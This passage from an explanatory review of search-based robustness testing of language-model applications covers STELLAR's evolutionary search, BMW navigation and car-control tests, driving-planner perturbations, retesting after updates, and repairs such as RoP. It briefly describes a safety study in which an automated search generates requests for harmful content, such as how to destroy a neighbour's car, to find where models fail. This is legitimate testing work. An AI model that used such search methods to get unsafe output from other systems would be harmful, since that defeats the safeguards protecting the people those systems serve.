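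| Perturbation | Deleted words, fillers such as "hm", words replaced by others that sound the same |

Thirteen features give 11,664,000 combinations. The program removes impossible ones, such as a car repair shop with a cuisine. GPT-4o-mini then turns the chosen features into a request of up to 12 words, for example "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4".

The application's reply receives two scores between 0 and 1, where 1 is best. For the response score, GPT-4o-mini judges whether the reply addresses the request (R), is brief (D) and offers a next step (P):

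response score = 0.55R + 0.30D + 0.15P

The content score measures how well the best venue in the reply matches the request. A request counts as a failure if either score is below 0.75.

In the invented generation below, A and B are the current requests. The algorithm swaps their cuisines to make C and D, then randomly changes D's perturbation.

| Request | Venue | Cuisine | Rating | Perturbation | Response score | Content score |
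|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Restaurant | Italian | 4 | None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | Bar | German | 5 | Fillers | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| C | Restaurant | German | 4 | None | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| D | Bar | Italian | 5 | Sound-alike words | 0.70 | 0.50 |

D is a failure. It also has the lowest scores on both measures, so it survives into the next generation. B survives too, because it scores lower than A and C on both measures. The next round combines and changes B and D. When neither of two requests is lower on both scores, the algorithm selects the one whose scores are less like the others'. The real search keeps 20 requests and removes near-duplicates.

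Unlike ABFS, STELLAR has no original input for comparison. A failure may come from the content of the request, its style, the perturbation or a combination of these. To find out whether the sound-alike words caused D's failure, a tester would have to rewrite the request without them and run it again.

The scoring rule also counts some good replies as failures. If each quality is graded 0, 0.5 or 1, a relevant reply that is a little wordy and offers no next step scores 0.70 and fails. Some wrong recommendations can also pass the content check. If a user asks for an Italian restaurant with a certain rating and the system suggests a Chinese one with that rating, the venue type matches and counts double. The content score is then at least (2 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.75, if the program divides by the total weight. Sorokin and colleagues cite this kind of mistake as an example of a failure, but only the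 response judge could catch it here.

### Two case studies

In the safety study, STELLAR tested six models with requests for harmful content, such as instructions for destroying a neighbour's car. The navigation study covered an open-source program, which recommends venues from a fixed set of business listings, and an industrial BMW system, which looks venues up online. Three of the four researchers worked at BMW.

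The paper compares STELLAR with random combinations of features and with a combinatorial method that covers interactions among four features at a time. The safety study also includes ASTRAL, an earlier tool that tries to cover combinations of features systematically. Each method had two hours per run in the safety study and three in the navigation study.

In the safety study, the share of STELLAR's requests that failed ranged from 27% for GPT-5-Chat to 80% for Mistral 7B, on average 2.2 times the share for the best other method. In the navigation study, the share ranged from 24% to 39%, on average 2.5 times that of the best other method. The judge was far from perfect, with an F1 score (which penalizes both missed failures and false alarms) of 0.79 for safety and 0.71 for navigation. The navigation score is based on only 30 questions and answers, which ten BMW participants had rated.

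The researchers grouped the failures in BMW's system into nine types. The last column shows how many of the failures of each type were found by STELLAR rather than by the other methods.

| Type of failure | Severity | Found by STELLAR |
|---|---|---|
| Call to the system fails | High | 91% |
| Language wrongly identified | High | 86% |
| Existing venue not found | High | 84% |
| Venue name misunderstood | Medium | 83% |
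| Wrong rating | Medium | 79% |
| Wrong intent | High | 64% |
| Technical text shown to the user | High | 60% |
| Empty reply | Medium | 57% |
| Search announced but not carried out | Low | 48% |

Testing the model alone would miss several of these failures. For instance, a change in the model's wording doesn't explain a failed call, and the search service may be the cause of a missing venue. But a failed call may also be unrelated to the request, in which case the algorithm wastes effort on variations of that request.

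A BMW testing expert with seven years' experience said that earlier tests had not revealed misunderstood venue names or technical text. Sorokin and colleagues conclude that STELLAR is especially good at finding such uncommon failures. The evidence for technical text is weak. STELLAR found 60% of these failures in the table, but a method that finds 2.5 times as many failures as each of two others would find about 56% of any type without being especially good at finding that type.

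*STELLAR* also claims in its conference abstract that its method "uncovers more categories of failures" than the other methods. But in the safety study, random testing covered more groups of similar failures than STELLAR on four of the six models and the same number on a fifth. STELLAR covered more only on GPT-5-Chat. An evolutionary search tends to produce many variations of a failure it has already found, which raises the number of failures without revealing another fault.

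### The same models in different applications

In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, the same group addresses this problem by rewarding requests that differ from earlier failures. The researchers also added two programs that control a car's windows, lights, heating and other functions, one open-source and one from BMW. The table shows average failures per two-hour run for a diversified search and random testing.

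| Application | GPT-4o: diversified, random | GPT-5: diversified, random |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation, open-source | 35, 22 | 128, 56 |
| Navigation, BMW | 121, 103 | 137, 123 |
| Car control, open-source | 49, 19 | 91, 40 |
| Car control, BMW | 293, 281 | 31, 32 |

Random testing found twice as many failures with GPT-5 as with GPT-4o in the open-source car-control program, but only about a ninth as many in BMW's. Speed may explain part of the second difference, since a slower model answers fewer requests in two hours. Still, a company that chose a model based on the results for one program could choose the wrong model for the other. This is good evidence that testers should examine the complete application.

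Diversified search was also much better than random testing on the open-source programs, but not on BMW's. The original STELLAR search found more failures in BMW's navigation system, between 152 and 245 depending on the model. But in samples of equal size across all applications and models, it covered 72% of the groups of similar failures, compared with 78% for both random testing and the better of the two diversified versions. A developer who wants a list of distinct faults to repair may therefore do nearly as well with random requests.

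*AgentPerturb* (2026) tests agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, and reports that their performance depends more on where an error enters than on what kind of error it is. Agents often passed on unverified information without recognising that it had changed. Even successful runs could take much more computation, which a test that checks only the final answer would miss. The experiments used two benchmarks and one agent program, and introduced each kind of error separately, so they do not cover joint perturbations.

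### Missing observations

Software that controls a vehicle also has to cope with failed sensors. In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues had language models drive a car in a highway simulator. At each step, the model read a description of the traffic and chose to accelerate, slow down, continue unchanged, or merge left or right.

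The researchers changed all three parts of the full input. They could switch the instruction between cautious and aggressive driving, remove the demonstrations, and change the test item by shuffling its details, adding noise or leaving out positions, speeds, accelerations or lanes. At least one of these four kinds of measurement had to remain, which gives 15 possible sets. The number of different settings is therefore

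2 instructions × 15 sets of measurements × 2 × 2 × 2 = 240

where each 2 at the end stands for demonstrations, noise or shuffling being on or off.

They searched these settings with Monte Carlo tree search. Each branch of the tree is a sequence of changes, such as removing the speeds and then adding noise. The algorithm repeatedly follows a branch that has given good results or that it has rarely tried, adds another change and measures the effect. It then updates the scores of the earlier steps on that branch, which influences the branch it chooses next.

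One measure of the effect is how much the model's choices vary. The program collects five answers for a setting and computes their entropy:

H = −Σₐ (Cₐ/5) ln(Cₐ/5) / ln 5

Cₐ is the number of times the model chose action a. If all five answers are "slow down", H is 0. If three are "slow down" and two are "accelerate", H is 0.42. The reward for a change is the increase in H from the previous setting. The researchers set the starting value of H to zero instead of measuring it, so the reward for the first change also includes any variation that was already there.

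High entropy does not by itself show that the software made a mistake. The safest action may be unclear without the speeds of nearby cars, and switching from cautious to aggressive driving can change the correct action. The test therefore partly measures how the model handles missing information and different instructions, not only its robustness to harmless changes. The researchers tried a second measure of variation and a third based on the simulator's reward, which penalises crashes.

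Entropy-guided searches visited about 60 of the 240 settings, and in 45% to 47% of those visited, the five answers included at least three different actions. A search of nearly all 240 settings gave 46%. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that a partial search can replace a full one. But a random quarter of the settings would also be expected to give about 46%, so these figures do not show that guided search is better than random choice. The researchers compare the two separately, on one model.

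The effect of missing information also varies between newer models. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.2's accuracy fell sharply when a small or moderate part of a map was hidden, while Gemini 3 Pro's improved when an intermediate amount was hidden. *ProbeLLM* (2026) applies Monte Carlo tree search to questions with verified answers, so it can look directly for wrong answers instead of uncertainty.

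### Retesting after a change

After editing the instruction or receiving a model update from a vendor, a developer needs to know whether old faults are gone and whether new ones have appeared. Rerunning saved failures can show whether the old faults are gone. To make this possible, the tester should store the instruction, demonstrations and test item separately, along with the list of changes, the model version, the model's raw output and how often the case failed. The choice of tests to rerun depends on what changed.

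| Change to the software | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| Model | All saved failures and a sample of inputs that used to pass |
| Instruction | The same, with any saved word changes applied to the new instruction where they still fit |
| Demonstrations | The same, starting with items that resemble an added or removed demonstration |
| Retrieval | Items for which the software now fetches different text |
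| Parser or output filter | The stored model outputs, without new queries to the model |

Joint failures need particular care after an edit to the instruction. A saved case might have replaced "tone" with "mood" in the old instruction, while the new instruction contains neither word. Rerunning the old full input would then test an instruction the product no longer uses. The tester can keep the changed item but has to search for a harmful change to the new instruction.

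Retesting only old failures also makes almost any change look like an improvement, because they were all wrong before and the number of errors among them can only fall or stay the same. Suppose a search found failures for 300 of 1,000 items, and the vendor then updates the model.

| Items | Failures before the update | Failures after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 300 with a saved failure | 300 | 60 |
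| 700 without one | 0 | 200 |
| All 1,000 | 300 | 260 |

A tester who reran only the saved failures would report that 80% of them no longer fail, but a new search over all the items shows a much smaller improvement and 200 new faults. Random variation can also make a repair look more effective than it is. If 100 of the saved cases each fail in only 60% of runs, about 40 will pass a single rerun even when nothing has changed.

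A new search takes many queries, so it may have to cover only a sample. At ABFS's average for news items, searching 100 items would take roughly 40,000 queries, and more if many of the searches fail. Rerunning 300 saved cases five times takes 1,500 queries. A developer could rerun the saved cases after every edit and run a new search before a release or after a model update. Random requests would probably be a useful addition, since they are easy to generate and found nearly as many failures as the diversified search in the BMW results.

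Developers should also set aside some of the saved failures and not use them while repairing the software. If they adjust the instruction until all 300 pass, those cases no longer show whether the repair works on similar inputs.

### Correcting the input before answering

One possible repair is to correct the input before answering it. Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Prompting*, propose a two-stage method called RoP. They give GPT-4o pairs of damaged and original questions, and it writes an instruction for correcting such damage, then a second for solving the corrected questions. The model under test corrects each new question in one call and answers it in another.

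The table shows the average accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo on six sets of arithmetic problems. Without any changes or repairs, it was 84.3%.

| Change to the question | No repair | Demonstrations with worked reasoning | RoP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or scrambled letters | 77.5% | 80.2% | 82.2% |
| Look-alike characters | 76.0% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| Reordered words | 78.4% | 79.9% | 80.2% |
| Words that sound the same | 72.2% | 79.0% | 81.7% |
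| Irrelevant facts | 58.9% | 58.4% | 74.0% |

RoP was clearly the best method when questions contained irrelevant facts. For the other changes, worked reasoning alone gave much of the benefit. An ordinary spelling checker was less reliable: on one set of problems with damaged letters, it lowered accuracy from 89.2% to 86.4%, while RoP raised it to 95.3%. Asking the model to correct and answer a question in one call also did worse than no repair in most tests.

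More capable models improved less. On AQUA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, the average accuracy of GPT-4o, o1-mini and o3-mini rose by 1.3 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the change. With about 250 questions, a single model's accuracy has a standard error of about 2.4 points.

The test questions were new, but the five kinds of change were the ones Mu and colleagues had used to write the instructions. Each kind also had its own instruction, such as correcting the spelling for damaged letters or removing extraneous details for irrelevant facts. Developers of a real product would not know in advance which instruction a message needed. The researchers also did not run a new search against the repaired system, so a tester might still find other changes that get past the correction.

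None of the paper's tables gives RoP's accuracy on unchanged questions, the kind most users would send, but one result suggests that RoP may lower it noticeably. On a set of commonsense questions, adding irrelevant facts lowered accuracy only from 77.6% to 74.8%, and RoP then lowered it to 70.8%. An instruction to remove details may have led the model to remove some that mattered.

RoP used 1.7 to 3 times as many tokens per question as no repair. Much of the increase came from writing the instructions, which is done only once but was spread over just 254 questions. Without the tokens used to write them, the ratio for damaged letters falls from 2.4 to about 1.3. A product with many users would therefore need fewer extra tokens per question than the published ratio suggests, though each user would still have to wait for two calls.

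### Learning from changed examples

Developers can also show the model examples of the changes it should expect. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, studied this using a task in which the model decides whether a statement follows from a table of facts, contradicts it or does neither. They changed the statements in five ways and updated the correct answer whenever a change, such as adding "not", altered it.

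For prompted models, they put changed statements into the demonstrations, each with its answer and the reasoning behind it. One version uses a separate prompt for each of the five kinds of change, and another covers them all in a single prompt. Because space is limited, the single prompt has either longer descriptions of the changes or more demonstrations. Zheng and Saparov's results with noisy demonstrations give some reason to expect that adding changed statements will help.

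Gupta and colleagues tested these prompts on 300 held-out statements of each kind, changed and unchanged. They could therefore measure any loss of performance on ordinary inputs, which Mu and colleagues left out of their tables. But the changed statements contain the same five kinds of change as the demonstrations, and Gupta and colleagues did not search for new changes that would make the prompts fail.

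Training a model on the changed examples instead can have large drawbacks. Gupta and colleagues further trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on 500 examples of one kind at a time. Before this further training, its accuracy on the original test set was 72.7%.

| Kind of change in the extra training | Accuracy on that kind, before and after | Accuracy on the original test set afterwards |
|---|---|---|
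| Typing errors | 57.3%, 59.2% | 75.3% |
| Negation | 46.9%, 71.9% | 66.9% |
| Numbers | 67.2%, 85.4% | 62.1% |
| Locations | 70.2%, 86.1% | 55.8% |
| Paraphrases | 67.1%, 66.8% | 73.6% |

The three repairs that worked best on the kind of change they targeted all lowered accuracy on unchanged statements, by 6 to 17 points. Training on changed numbers also lowered accuracy on statements with typing errors from 57.3% to 47.3%, although it helped with changed locations. A developer who tested only the kind of failure being repaired would have missed both losses.

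Jin and colleagues tested their retrained BERT more strictly by attacking it again, and the gain was small. Neither RoP nor the demonstrations of Gupta and colleagues were tested with a new search like this, so their results show how well the repairs handle familiar changes but not how many failures a determined tester could still find.
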